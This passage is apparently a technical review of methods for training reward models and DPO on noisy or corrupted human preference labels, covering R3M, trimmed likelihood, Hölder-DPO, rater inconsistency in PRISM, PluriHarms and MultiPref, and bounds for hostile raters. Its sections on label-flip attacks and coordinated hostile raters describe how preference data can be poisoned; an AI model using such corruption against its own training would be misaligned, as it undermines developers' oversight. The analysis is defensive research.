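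A positive offset doesn't mean that a label is wrong. With λ = 0.1, every label with a margin below log 9, or about 2.2, gets a positive offset, even if the reward model gives that label a probability of 85%. R3M limits positive offsets to labels with a probability below 50% only if λ is at least 0.5. The offsets also don't describe how people make mistakes. If two answers have equal rewards and δ = 2, the formula gives a probability of 88% to whichever label the rater supplies, so the probabilities of the two possible labels add up to 176%. It is safer to think of R3M as a loss function with a capped slope.

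### A theorem about ordinary maximum likelihood

Bukharin and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified setting with a finite list of prompts and responses and a separate reward for each of the p prompt–response pairs. At most s of the n labels have a nonzero true offset, and constants bound the rewards and offsets. With λ = 1/n, their theorem says that, with overwhelming probability,

(squared reward error) + (average squared offset error) ≤ K (4s/n + C₀p/n),

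where the reward error gives more weight to comparisons that occur often, and K and C₀ don't depend on n. When every label is correct, maximum likelihood has an error of order p/n. As long as s is no larger than p, the wrong labels leave that order unchanged. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that R3M can learn the true reward and identify the outliers if their number grows more slowly than n.

The choice of λ undermines this conclusion. In the theorem, the objective averages the loss over n labels but sums the penalty. With λ = 1/n, multiplying the objective by n gives each label's offset a penalty of weight 1. Increasing an offset δ reduces that label's loss at a rate of 1 − σ(m + δ), which is always below 1, so the penalty grows faster than the loss falls. Every offset is therefore zero, and the estimator is ordinary maximum likelihood with a limit on the size of the rewards.

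So the theorem is a result about the standard method. It shows that a few bounded corruptions do limited damage when there are many labels, but it gives no reason to prefer R3M. It also doesn't show that R3M can identify outliers. If no true offset is larger than C, setting all the offsets to zero already gives an average squared error of at most sC²/n, which is as good as the theorem's bound.

Making λ slightly smaller would not fix the proof. The proof requires λ to be at least as large as the gradient of every label, including honest upsets, where a rater picks the answer with the lower reward. An honest upset on the comparison with the largest reward gap has as large a gradient as any wrong label. If the data contain such an upset, any λ large enough for the proof also keeps the wrong labels' offsets at zero.

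The constants are also large. If no reward difference exceeds 1.4 and no offset exceeds 1, K is about 700. The bound is then smaller than the largest possible error only when fewer than about 0.3% of labels are wrong.

In their experiments, Bukharin and colleagues applied the penalty to each label separately, with λ between 0.1 and 0.9. On that scale, the theorem's value of λ is 1. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not cover the version of R3M that caps a label's influence.

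### When the share of wrong labels stays fixed

If the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than n, their share shrinks. For example, 100 wrong labels among 10,000 is 1%, but 1,000 among a million is 0.1%. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, object that the share of wrong labels in preference data doesn't shrink as developers collect more. If 5% of labels are always wrong, the term 4s/n stays at 0.2 however large n gets.

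The lasting error is easy to calculate for random flips. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, write η for the true probability that people prefer answer A. If a fraction ε of labels flips at random, the share of labels that favours A is

q = (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η).

Maximum likelihood converges to a margin of log(q/(1 − q)) instead of the true margin, log(η/(1 − η)). For η = 95% and ε = 20%, q is 77%, so the fitted margin is 1.2 and the true one is 2.9. More labels make the estimate more precise but do not remove this bias.

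R3M's offsets replace this error with a different one. Suppose raters label the same comparison many times, as in the theorem's setting. The fitted reward then settles where the labels on the two sides pull equally hard, which gives these predicted preferences for A:

| True preference | Flipped labels | Standard fit | R3M, λ = 0.1 | R3M, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | None | 62% | 94% | 62% |
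| 62% | 20% | 57% | 93% | 57% |
| 95% | None | 95% | 99.5% | 96% |
| 95% | 20% | 77% | 97% | 78% |

With λ = 0.1, R3M nearly restores the strong preference but turns a mild one into near certainty, even when no label is wrong. With λ = 0.75, it leaves mild preferences alone but corrects almost nothing. The answers stay in the same order in every row, which is enough for ranking them, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the reward differences.

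*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, with between 0% and 50% of the labels swapped. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average margin for DeBERTa, a small model, and swapping 33% halved it for the larger Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy on pairs didn't change in step with the margin, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss the damage.

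A developer who knows the flip rate ε can remove this bias with rDPO, which gives each label a weight of (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and its reverse a weight of −ε/(1 − 2ε). For a flip rate of 20%, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33, and in the example above, 0.77 × 1.33 − 0.23 × 0.33 recovers the true 95%. This works only if the flips are random. *ROPO* (2024), which presents another robust loss, describes random flips at equal rates in both directions as the standard assumption.

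When labels are flipped in a pattern, more data can't even recover which answer people prefer. Suppose 62% of people prefer the longer answer, but a quarter of the labels that should favour it are reversed. Only 46.5% of the labels then favour the longer answer. Honest raters with a mild preference for short answers would produce exactly the same labels.

Luo and colleagues also calculate how reliably a
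 test can tell whether a single label is correct or flipped. If the true rewards are known and the two cases are equally likely, the best possible test errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|m|) at margin m, which is 38% for a 62% preference and 4.7% at a margin of 3. Finding every flip among n labels requires margins of around log n, or 11.5 for 100,000 labels. Rare errors are even harder to confirm. If 5% of labels are wrong, a label that contradicts a 95% prediction is about as likely to be a real but unlikely preference as a mistake.

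### R3M on robots and Llama-2

Bukharin and colleagues first tested R3M on three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper. They generated the labels from the true reward and corrupted them in three ways:

- Stochastic labels followed the Bradley–Terry model, with more randomness at higher settings.
- Myopic labels gave too much weight to the end of each clip.
- Irrational labels were wrong on the clearest comparisons, which made up 6%, 12.5% or 25% of each batch.

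Each type of noise had three levels, and R3M did better than standard training in 26 of the 27 combinations. The score is the return as a fraction of what a robot trained on the true reward achieves. At the middle level of stochastic noise, R3M raised the score from 0.41 to 0.65 for Hopper and from 0.67 to 0.85 for Ant. With 25% irrational labels, both methods largely failed, with standard training scoring between 0.08 and 0.21 and R3M between 0.16 and 0.26.

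These results are weak evidence that R3M works by removing outliers. The stochastic labels contain no outliers, because they follow the model that standard training assumes, with every reward divided by the same number. R3M also had more chances to do well, because the researchers chose λ from nine values based on the final policy's performance, and standard training has no such setting. The chosen values ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 with no obvious pattern.

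For language models, the researchers combined R3M with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's reward is a constant times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under a frozen reference copy, so margins and offsets work as before. The researchers trained Llama-2 7B on HH for dialogue and on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Claude 3 Sonnet then compared the outputs for 800 prompts with those of the model before preference training.

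| Method | Dialogue win rate | Summarisation win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| DPO with dropout | 61.9% | 53.9% |
| SLiC-HF, another preference loss | 62.3% | 58.4% |
| Data filtering | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| R3M with DPO | 64.1% | 62.1% |

Data filtering trains a DPO model, discards the pairs that model gives a small margin, and trains again, so it takes twice as much compute. It narrowly beat R3M on summaries but had the lowest win rate in this table on dialogue. With 800 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so R3M's lead of just over four points over DPO is suggestive but not decisive. The models are also old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

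R3M gave a positive offset to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarisation labels. Claude 3 agreed with these labels less often than with the rest, so the offsets do reflect some difference between the labels. But these percentages depend on λ and don't measure how many labels are wrong. For summarisation, the researchers tried λ values of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85, which give a label an offset when its margin is below −0.6, −1.1 and −1.7 respectively.

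### Trimmed maximum likelihood

A developer can also drop suspicious labels entirely. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use trimmed maximum likelihood, which looks for the reward weights that best explain a share 1 − ε of the data. Trying every subset would take far too long, so their algorithm alternates between two steps:

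1. Keep the share 1 − ε of labels that the current weights make most probable.
2. Refit the weights to those labels.

The R3M algorithm stops when the fit barely improves. It may not find the best subset, but the proof requires only an approximate stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the fit much.

Their adversary inspects the data and may rewrite any fraction ε of the comparisons, both responses and labels. To handle altered responses, the algorithm first rescales the features and filters out unusual comparisons. If the data cover all directions of the feature space well, the error in the weights is nearly proportional to ε. As the fixed-share calculation suggests, this error doesn't vanish as n grows.

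Under a weaker assumption about coverage, Mandal and colleagues bound how much better the fitted weights can explain each label, on average, than the true weights do. For single responses the bound is

6ε√d + c (d/N) log(N/δ),

where d is the number of features, N the number of comparisons, c a constant and δ here the failure probability. Only the second term shrinks with more data. With 1% wrong labels and 4,096 features, the first term is 3.8. Even the true weights have an average log-loss of at most 0.69 on clean labels, so a bound of 3.8 is useless at that size. The method suits a reward with a modest number of named features better than the internal features of a language model, and Mandal and colleagues leave language models to future work. Nika, Mandal and colleagues, in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend the approach to several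 agents and again get bounds that depend on ε.

The developer also has to choose a value for ε when trimming, and too high a value distorts the results from clean data. If 62 of every 100 labels favour the longer answer and the developer trims 5%, all five dropped labels come from the other 38. The remaining split of 62 to 33 gives a weight on length of 0.63 instead of 0.49. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes a related filter that adjusts how much data it excludes.

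When wrong labels are obvious, trimming identifies them much better than offsets do. Luo and colleagues simulated comparisons using a linear reward, with 5% or 10% of the labels wrong, all on comparisons with a true margin of at least 3.5. Their own method, RW-DPO, gives each label a weight between 0 (reverse it) and 1 (trust it fully).

| Method | Wrong labels flagged | Correct labels flagged | Flags that were right |
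|---|---|---|---|
| Offsets with an absolute-value penalty, as in R3M | 99% | 35% | 19% |
| Trimmed likelihood | 94% | 0.4% | 95% |
| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |

When labels were flipped at random, however, the robust methods improved the overall size of the estimated weights but hardly changed their direction. The angle between the estimated and true weights was 0.383 for plain logistic regression, between 0.374 and 0.383 for the robust methods, and 0.150 for a fit to the correct labels. When flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, the angle was 0.591 for plain regression, 0.566 for the best robust method, and 0.153 for a fit to the correct labels.

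### Hölder-DPO and vanishing influence

R3M limits the pull of a contradicted label to λ but does not reduce it further, however extreme the contradiction. Statisticians call an estimator redescending if an outlier's influence returns to zero as the outlier becomes more extreme. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) introduces a loss with this property, Hölder-DPO. In the paper's analysis, this loss multiplies a flipped label's usual pull by σ(m)^γ. With the default γ = 2, the pull at a margin of −3 falls from 0.95 to 0.002.

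The loss used in practice is an approximation, and its derivative is proportional to σ(m)²σ(−m)² when γ = 2. A label with a margin of −3 then has exactly as much influence as one with a margin of 3, and about 3% as much as one with a margin of zero. The model therefore learns mostly from pairs it is unsure about. At the start of training, the model is identical to its reference copy, so all margins are zero and all labels have equal influence. The majority of labels sets the direction of training, and labels that contradict it lose influence as training proceeds.

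Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to labels with a high loss, seems to be redescending, although Fujisawa and colleagues say that no earlier version of DPO is. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) gives Dr. DPO's weight for each pair as proportional to exp(−loss/β′), where β′ is a setting. Since the loss is −log σ(m), this expression equals σ(m)^(1/β′), so the weight also goes to zero for extreme outliers.

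Hölder-DPO performed better in tests by Fujisawa and colleagues. On a multilingual dialogue dataset with 40% of labels flipped, an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model won 63.1% of comparisons when trained with Hölder-DPO, 60.6% with Dr. DPO and 58.0% with DPO. In a test on film reviews, they first removed pairs with nearly equal true rewards, which makes flipped labels easier to recognise than they would be in ordinary data.

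The R3M paper also uses the trained model to estimate how many labels are wrong. The estimate assumes that a model with the true rewards would give flipped labels a probability close to zero. This assumption fails for close comparisons. If the true rewards give one response a 62% chance of being preferred, a flipped label has a probability of 38%.

Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic's HH data were wrong, without any added flips. Removing the suspected labels raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, for every training method, and plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. So the filter removed pairs that were bad for training. It is much less certain that a quarter of the labels are wrong, since R3M gave offsets to only 1.2% of labels in the same dataset. Hölder-DPO's estimate also depends on γ. In the film-review test, where 40% of the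 labels were wrong, it ranged from 24% to 44%.

Fujisawa and colleagues inspected some of the removed pairs by hand. Many involved harmful requests that a model should refuse, but both answers provided the requested information, and the rankings were inconsistent. Raters of these pairs had no good answer to choose, which is a different problem from a misclick.

### Robust losses that don't find the wrong labels

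Researchers have proposed many other versions of DPO for noisy data. *PORT* (2026) groups them into methods that smooth labels, filter pairs or reweight them. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) penalise overconfidence where the preference signal is weak.

Smoothing labels can do harm. cDPO mixes every label with its reverse, which moves the fit further towards a tie. In the earlier example, flipping 20% of the labels reduces a 95% preference to 77%, and cDPO with the correct flip rate reduces it to 66%. Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B with 20% to 40% of labels flipped. cDPO lost to plain DPO more often than it won at every noise level in both of their tasks. rDPO and Dr. DPO won more often than they lost.

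The best recent methods perform well even though they identify wrong labels poorly. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 comparisons and measured its win rate against a model trained with DPO on the original labels. Plain DPO's win rate fell from 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped to 34.5% with 30% flipped. RW-DPO and *PLC-DPO* (2026), which treats each label as possibly correct, flipped or tied, stayed between 53% and 55%.

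However, RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the unflipped labels. Luo and colleagues recalculated PLC-DPO's corrections from the final model and found that they fell on flipped labels no more often than they would by chance. Both methods also beat plain DPO when the researchers added no flips. Much of their advantage probably comes from preventing overconfidence in general, so a good win rate under noise is poor evidence that a method can identify wrong labels.

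Patterned errors cause more trouble. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels according to response length, which created a bias towards short answers. When at least 20% of labels were flipped, Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO. A plausible reason is that the model first learned the bias and then gave less weight to the unflipped labels that contradicted it. Luo and colleagues note a similar weakness in RW-DPO, which starts from a plain DPO fit and stays near it. Even a minority of flipped labels can bias that fit if the flips follow a pattern.

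### A consistent minority looks like noise

All these methods identify suspect labels by how badly they fit the shared reward, and labels from an honest minority fit badly too. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a cautious answer to a medical question, 20% prefer a direct one, and nobody makes a mistake. With many labels, maximum likelihood predicts that 80% prefer the cautious answer, while R3M with λ = 0.1 predicts 97.5%. Trimming the worst-fitting 20% of labels leaves only those favouring the cautious answer. Hölder-DPO's practical loss keeps pushing the prediction towards certainty, and its estimate of the share of contaminated labels would then be 20%.

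Some researchers do not distinguish wrong labels from minority preferences. Bukharin and colleagues list personal bias among the reasons for incorrect labels. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), on training image generators, counts wrong labels as a kind of minority preference and aims at "rectifying the negative influence of minority preferences". But a minority label is often defensible. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), an expert reviewed minority labels in two datasets, one of them about sexist posts, and found a reasonable justification for most of the labels.

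Treating every label as a sincere opinion would also be a mistake, because a method that preserves all disagreement would keep any labels that express no real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many labels are of this kind, and that developers should check for them before deciding how to combine the labels.

A partial solution is to remove only labels that contradict something else the rater said. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses quality grades as well as preferences, and filters out pairs in which the preferred answer has the lower grade. This is much safer than removing labels because they fit the majority poorly. But it doesn't settle what to do with raters who prefer the other answer, because the method is meant to preserve disagreement among raters who prefer the same answer but differ on how good the answers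 are.

Knowing who gave each label would help distinguish mistakes from a consistent minority view, which shows up as a few people with many contradicted labels. Asking the same rater again would also help, because someone who misclicked will probably change their answer, while someone with a settled view won't. Repeating only the questions that R3M flagged would have added about one question per hundred in the dialogue data and eleven per hundred in the summarisation data.

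## How real raters differ in PRISM, PluriHarms and MultiPref

Asking the same person twice also helps test the sparsity assumption. So far the support for it is indirect. Xu and Bastani's hospitals differed on few coefficients, and R3M flagged few dialogue labels. Three datasets allow a closer look at people. PRISM contains conversations between about 1,500 people and various language models, with each person's scores for the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer certain prompts. MultiPref contains comparisons of model answers by both crowd workers and experts.

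### The same rater on similar prompts

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM and PluriHarms for cases where one person had scored two prompts with nearly the same meaning. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median rater's own rate |
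|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

The two PRISM rates are hard to reconcile. An appendix reports 43,933 similar pairs at the same threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent, and the median of 56.4% seems to come from that larger pool. Neither rate measures instability alone, because only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts and replies. PRISM participants score several models' replies to the same message, so the larger pool probably contains many pairs of different replies, which deserve different scores.

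The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem, because all 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers considered one prompt more harmful in four of those pairs. The three equivalent pairs are a better test, and on those the two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of the 281 observations and by more than 30 points in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

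Even 29% is far too many to call wrong labels rare, and a few bad raters don't explain them. For each rater and each harm theme, such as privacy or self-harm, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance in random groups of that rater's scores. A ratio of 1 means the rater is no more consistent within a theme than across random prompts. Most raters averaged below 1, and the ratios varied continuously, with no separate cluster of bad raters. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio. After accounting for those traits, themes explained about half of the remaining variance in the ratio and raters only 11%. Removing a few raters would therefore leave most of the inconsistency.

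This is evidence against the idea that only a few raters cause the problem. It is weaker evidence on whether each rater differs from the centre on only a few entries, because day-to-day changes in a score are noise rather than lasting differences.

### When errors lean one way

The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average than the other half. Averaging would cancel the errors of inconsistent raters if their scores were too high as often as too low, but it can't remove a bias in one direction.

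The median doesn't help either. Suppose the more consistent half of the raters give a prompt scores centred on 70, the other half give scores centred on 57, and each half has a standard deviation of 20. The mean of all the scores is 63.5, and so are the median and the mean after trimming equal shares from both ends. A median protects against values far from the rest, but a shift of 13 points is smaller than the ordinary spread, and half of the raters share it. Recruiting more raters would make the estimate more precise, but it would still centre on 63.5.

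Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five raters who decide by majority whether a prompt is harmful. They report that filtering out the less consistent raters flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix lists 17 flips when only the more consistent half votes and 11 when only the less consistent half does. Seventeen flips would be about 11% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, so the 18.6% may combine the two counts.

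It isn't clear that the filtered verdicts are better. The ratio penalises any spread within a theme, so a rater who scores mild requests differently from serious ones can look less consistent than a rater who gives every request in the theme a 90. The lower scores may come partly from people who judge case by case. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters this way improves a reward model. Until someone tests that, a developer who filters by this ratio may mainly be selecting stricter raters.

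### Experts and crowd workers

In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two experts labelled each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of them, so a group's majority label often depends on an arbitrary rule for breaking ties. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) avoided this by focusing on the 2,885 items where the two experts gave the same label as each other and the two crowd workers did too. The two groups' labels still differed on 23.6% of these items, and the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

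These figures don't establish that experts and crowd workers want different things. Suppose 80% of both groups prefer answer A on every item and nobody declares a tie. Two people from the same group both pick A with probability 64% and both pick B with probability 4%. Among items where both pairs agree internally, the share with opposite winners is then

2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / (0.64 + 0.04)² = 11%.

So chance alone could produce 9.2%. A better test would compare how often an expert and a crowd worker disagree to how often two members of the same group do. If the groups have the same preferences on every item, the two rates should be equal.

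The data do show widespread disagreement. The experts' disagreements extend beyond a few contested items, and the groups diverge about as often on close contests as on lopsided ones. With ties broken by a fixed rule, the groups' labels differed on 48% of items when the competing models were close in quality and on 51% when they were far apart. The gap in model quality is a crude measure of difficulty, since a strong model can still give a poor answer to a particular prompt.

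MultiPref is evidence against raters deviating on only a few items, but it doesn't show whether they differ on only a few reward weights. A rater who differs from the centre only in the weight on length can pick differently on any comparison between answers of unequal length, so differences in a few weights can cause disagreement on almost every item.

Averages can hide these differences between raters. Expert and crowd labels rank MultiPref's six models in the same order, but Jha calculates that with ten models spread over the same range, there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing places. A reward model learns from individual labels, so a stable ranking of six models is weak evidence that its training data is reliable.

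### Many differences along a few directions

Raters may differ on many weights at once if the differences go together. Someone who wants more caution may also want more disclaimers, milder language and fewer jokes. With w for the shared weights, the simplest version gives rater i the weights

wᵢ = w + aᵢu,

where u is one list of changes that applies to everyone and aᵢ is a single number for the rater. If there are 50 weights, this rater may differ from the centre on all 50. MOLAR would have to estimate 50 deviations, but someone who knew u would have to estimate only aᵢ. Models with a few such directions are called low-rank.

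The gap in PluriHarms looks a little like a difference in strictness. A rater who scores every prompt ten points lower than others do differs on every prompt, but only in that one respect. Pairwise comparisons would hide this difference, since they don't show the level of a rater's scores.

When raters differ along a single direction, the entry-wise median is still sensible, because it gives the weights of a rater with the median value of a. With several directions, it may give weights unlike any mixture of the raters' views, as in the earlier example of three raters who each care about only one thing.

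Several recent reward models are low-rank. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns a small set of base reward functions from all raters together and describes each rater as a mixture of them, so only the mixture has to be estimated for a new rater. The mixture weights can't be negative, so the model can represent a rater who ignores a base reward but not one who dislikes what it measures. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) allows negative weights. A rater who reverses every preference then fits the model as well as a sincere one, because changing the sign of all the weights reverses the reward. A low-rank model with negative weights therefore doesn't protect against hostile raters.

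The method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) needs 10 to 20 answers from a new user to personalise responses. In a test with real people, its personalised responses beat GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) simulated raters who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length. With ten labels from a new rater, their model predicted about 70% of that rater's preferences. When they instead fitted personal weights to features learned without rater identities, the result was no better than one reward model for everyone, so the identities mattered during the original training as well as afterwards.

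These results suggest that a few numbers per person can capture useful differences, but they don't show that a low-rank description beats a sparse one. Barreto and colleagues built their simulated raters from the same kind of weighted sum that their model assumes. Freedman also used simulated raters. The 67% figure comes from real people, but from a comparison of personalisation with no personalisation. On Xu and Bastani's hospital data a low-rank method did poorly, though hospitals may not differ from each other in the same ways that raters do.

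The two approaches also suggest different ways to spend a labelling budget. Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. With m raters who give n labels each, the main part of the bound grows with

(variance within raters / n + variance between raters) / m.

For a fixed total of nm labels, this is smallest when each rater gives one label. More labels from the same people never remove the error from sampling too few people. Methods that take a median across separate fits instead need many labels from each rater. A low-rank model can share its base rewards across raters, but it still needs several labels from each person to learn what that person wants.

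### Why comparisons don't reveal the average reward

Comparisons from a mixed population, however many there are, can't in general determine the average of everyone's rewards, which a developer might aim for after giving up on finding a centre. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove this in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* by constructing two populations with different average rewards that produce the same labels.

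In the first population, everyone's reward for answer B is 0.69 higher than for answer A, so each person picks A one third of the time. In the second, half of the people prefer B by about 6.9 and the other half prefer A by 0.69. Those who prefer B almost never pick A, and those who prefer A pick it two thirds of the time, so A again gets one third of the picks overall. The average advantage of B is 0.69 in the first population and about 3.1 in the second. Raising the strong preference from 6.9 to 20 would barely change the picks but would raise the second average to about 9.7. Once someone picks B nearly every time, their picks carry almost no information about how much more they like it.

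*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that even the order of the average rewards can be impossible to learn, for any continuous model of preference. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 2 and 40% prefer B by 6. B then wins 47% of comparisons, although its average reward is 1.2 higher. B would also win 47% of comparisons if everyone preferred A by 0.12.

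Ordinary maximum likelihood orders answers by how often they beat the alternatives in the dataset, so the order can depend on which alternatives the developer included. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which raising the share of a third answer from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks higher. They also estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in public opinion surveys. For 20% of the questions, changing how often each option appeared could change the ranking.

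Linking labels to people helps. If each type of rater labels the same comparison once, and the developer keeps only the unanimous results, the odds that B wins are

Π σ(Δᵤ) / Π σ(−Δᵤ) = e^(Σ Δᵤ),

where Δᵤ is the advantage of B for type u. The logarithm of the odds is the sum of the advantages, and dividing it by the number of types gives the average. In a test with three simulated types who preferred different lengths, this approach raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% of test pairs. It wastes a lot of data, since it discards every comparison on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no consistent method of their direct kind, which trains the language model without a reward model, can use those comparisons. Fitting a reward model for each type and averaging the results avoids the waste, if there are enough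 labels for each fit.

Even a separate fit for each rater measures strong preferences poorly. Someone who prefers B by 6 picks it 99.8% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 7 does so 99.9% of the time. Telling them apart would take thousands of labels on the same pair. A median across raters depends much less on these extreme values, which is a good reason to use it.

### Labels that could separate the two descriptions

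A low-rank model assumes that the ways people differ are correlated. A developer can test this with pairwise labels only by knowing who gave each one. In a closely related result, *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that if rewards are normally distributed, pairwise choices can't reveal how the rewards for different answers are correlated, but choices of the best of three answers can.

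Existing datasets are only partly suitable. PRISM records who gave each score, but no two people rated the same item. *PEBS* (2026) trains a pooled reward model on part of PRISM, using 26,876 preference pairs from 1,391 people. That is about 19 pairs per person, which is too few to fit many personal weights. The model correctly predicts 64% of the choices of people outside its training data. The other 36% could reflect personal taste, noise or the model's mistakes.

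A purpose-built dataset could be fairly small. For example, 200 raters could each label the same 100 comparisons and relabel 20 of them a week later, for a total of 24,000 labels. The comparisons would be chosen so that ten named features, such as length and caution, vary independently.

The repeated labels show how much of the disagreement lasts. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, code a pick of A as 1 and a pick of B as −1, and let m be a rater's long-run average on a question. If τ is the variance of m across raters, then

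(disagreement between two raters) − (disagreement of one rater with themselves) = τ/2.

Suppose a question splits the labels evenly. If everyone picks at random, raters disagree with each other 50% of the time and with their own earlier answers 50% of the time, so τ is zero. If half always pick A and half always pick B, two raters still disagree 50% of the time but nobody changes their answer, so τ is 1. Anonymous labels would look the same in both cases. The proposed dataset would have 4,000 repeats, enough to measure the average rate of self-disagreement to within a percentage point or two. Raters who remember their first answers would make τ look too large, so some time needs to pass before a question is repeated. Saravanan and colleagues also recommend letting people decline to choose, because a forced choice hides the lack of a preference.

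If τ is close to zero, there are few lasting differences for either model to describe. Otherwise, the developer can look for shared directions by splitting each rater's 100 first-round comparisons into two halves, fitting the ten weights separately on each, and calculating the covariance across raters between the deviations in the two halves. Random errors in the two halves are independent, so on average only lasting differences contribute to the covariance. The strongest direction should explain about 10% of the lasting variation if each rater deviates on one randomly chosen feature, and nearly all of it if everyone differs along a single direction.

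This check works even when the individual fits are poor. With 50 labels per rater and fairly even choices, each weight has a standard error of about 0.28. A difference of 0.2 would be too small to detect in one rater, but differences of that typical size across 200 raters would be detectable at about four standard errors.

A strong shared direction doesn't rule out sparsity, because all the raters might differ only on length. To test for sparsity, the developer can replace the ten features with ten random mixtures of them (a rotation). This doesn't change the predictions of an unpenalised pooled or low-rank fit, but sparse differences stop being sparse. If a sparse model predicts held-out labels better with the original features than with the mixtures, the raters' differences are sparse in the named features. If it does equally well with both, its advantage probably comes from pulling noisy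 estimates towards the centre. Comparing it with a low-rank model that has the same number of personal parameters would then show whether the sparse or the low-rank model predicts people better.

PluriHarms would already support a rough first attempt, because its raters scored many of the same prompts. One could subtract each prompt's median score and measure how much of the remaining variation lies along a few directions. The first direction would probably be strictness, so the result would be more informative after also subtracting each rater's average.

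## Learning when a fixed share of raters is hostile

Hostile raters are harder to detect when honest raters consistently differ from one another. In *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Qiao and Valiant (2017) worked out how much damage hostile raters can do in that situation, which depends heavily on how many labels each person gives. Their motivating example is a phone keyboard that learns from its users' typos. Each person types too little to learn from alone, people make different typos, and a group of users might work together to corrupt the suggestions.

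Each rater supplies a batch of k labels, and each label is one of d possible outcomes. A share ε of raters is hostile and may submit anything, even after seeing the honest labels. This covers strategic raters, who have goals of their own, if they are counted in that share. Each honest rater draws labels independently from a personal distribution within total variation distance η of the centre. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. With only two outcomes, A and B, it is the difference in the probability of A.

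The best achievable error is of order

η + ε/√k,

no matter how many raters take part.

### Two truths behind the same data

Suppose 10% of raters are hostile, all honest raters have the same preferences (η = 0), and each rater gives one label. If half of all the labels favour A, honest raters might pick A 44.4% of the time while every hostile rater picks A (0.9 × 44.4% + 10% = 50%), or they might pick A 55.6% of the time while every hostile rater picks B (0.9 × 55.6% = 50%). Both cases produce the same data however many raters are added. The safest guess for how often honest raters pick A is 50%, which is wrong by 5.6 percentage points in either case.

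Now suppose each rater gives 100 labels. A rater who picks A every time stands out, because an honest rater's count has a standard deviation of only about five. To hide, the hostile raters must submit counts that make the overall distribution of counts look the same under both truths. They can do this only if the two honest distributions of counts are within ε/(1 − ε), or 0.11, of each other in total variation. By a normal approximation, the two truths can then be no further apart than 49.3% and 50.7%, so a guess of 50% is now wrong by only 0.7 points. When the truth is 49.3%, the hostile raters pick A about 56 times in 100 on average, which is unremarkable for an honest rater.

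Differences among honest raters widen the gap further. If an honest rater can differ from the centre by up to η = 5 points, the centre could be 44.3% with every honest rater leaning up to 49.3%, or 55.7% with every honest rater leaning down to 50.7%. The data are the same as before, but the best guess of 50% is now wrong by 5.7 points in either case. Qiao and Valiant use a two-outcome construction of this kind to prove that no method can guarantee an error below η + ε/√(8k) with probability above one half.

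The table shows η + ε/√k for 10% hostile raters, ignoring constants.

| Labels per rater | Honest raters identical (η = 0) | Honest raters within 5 points (η = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.082 |
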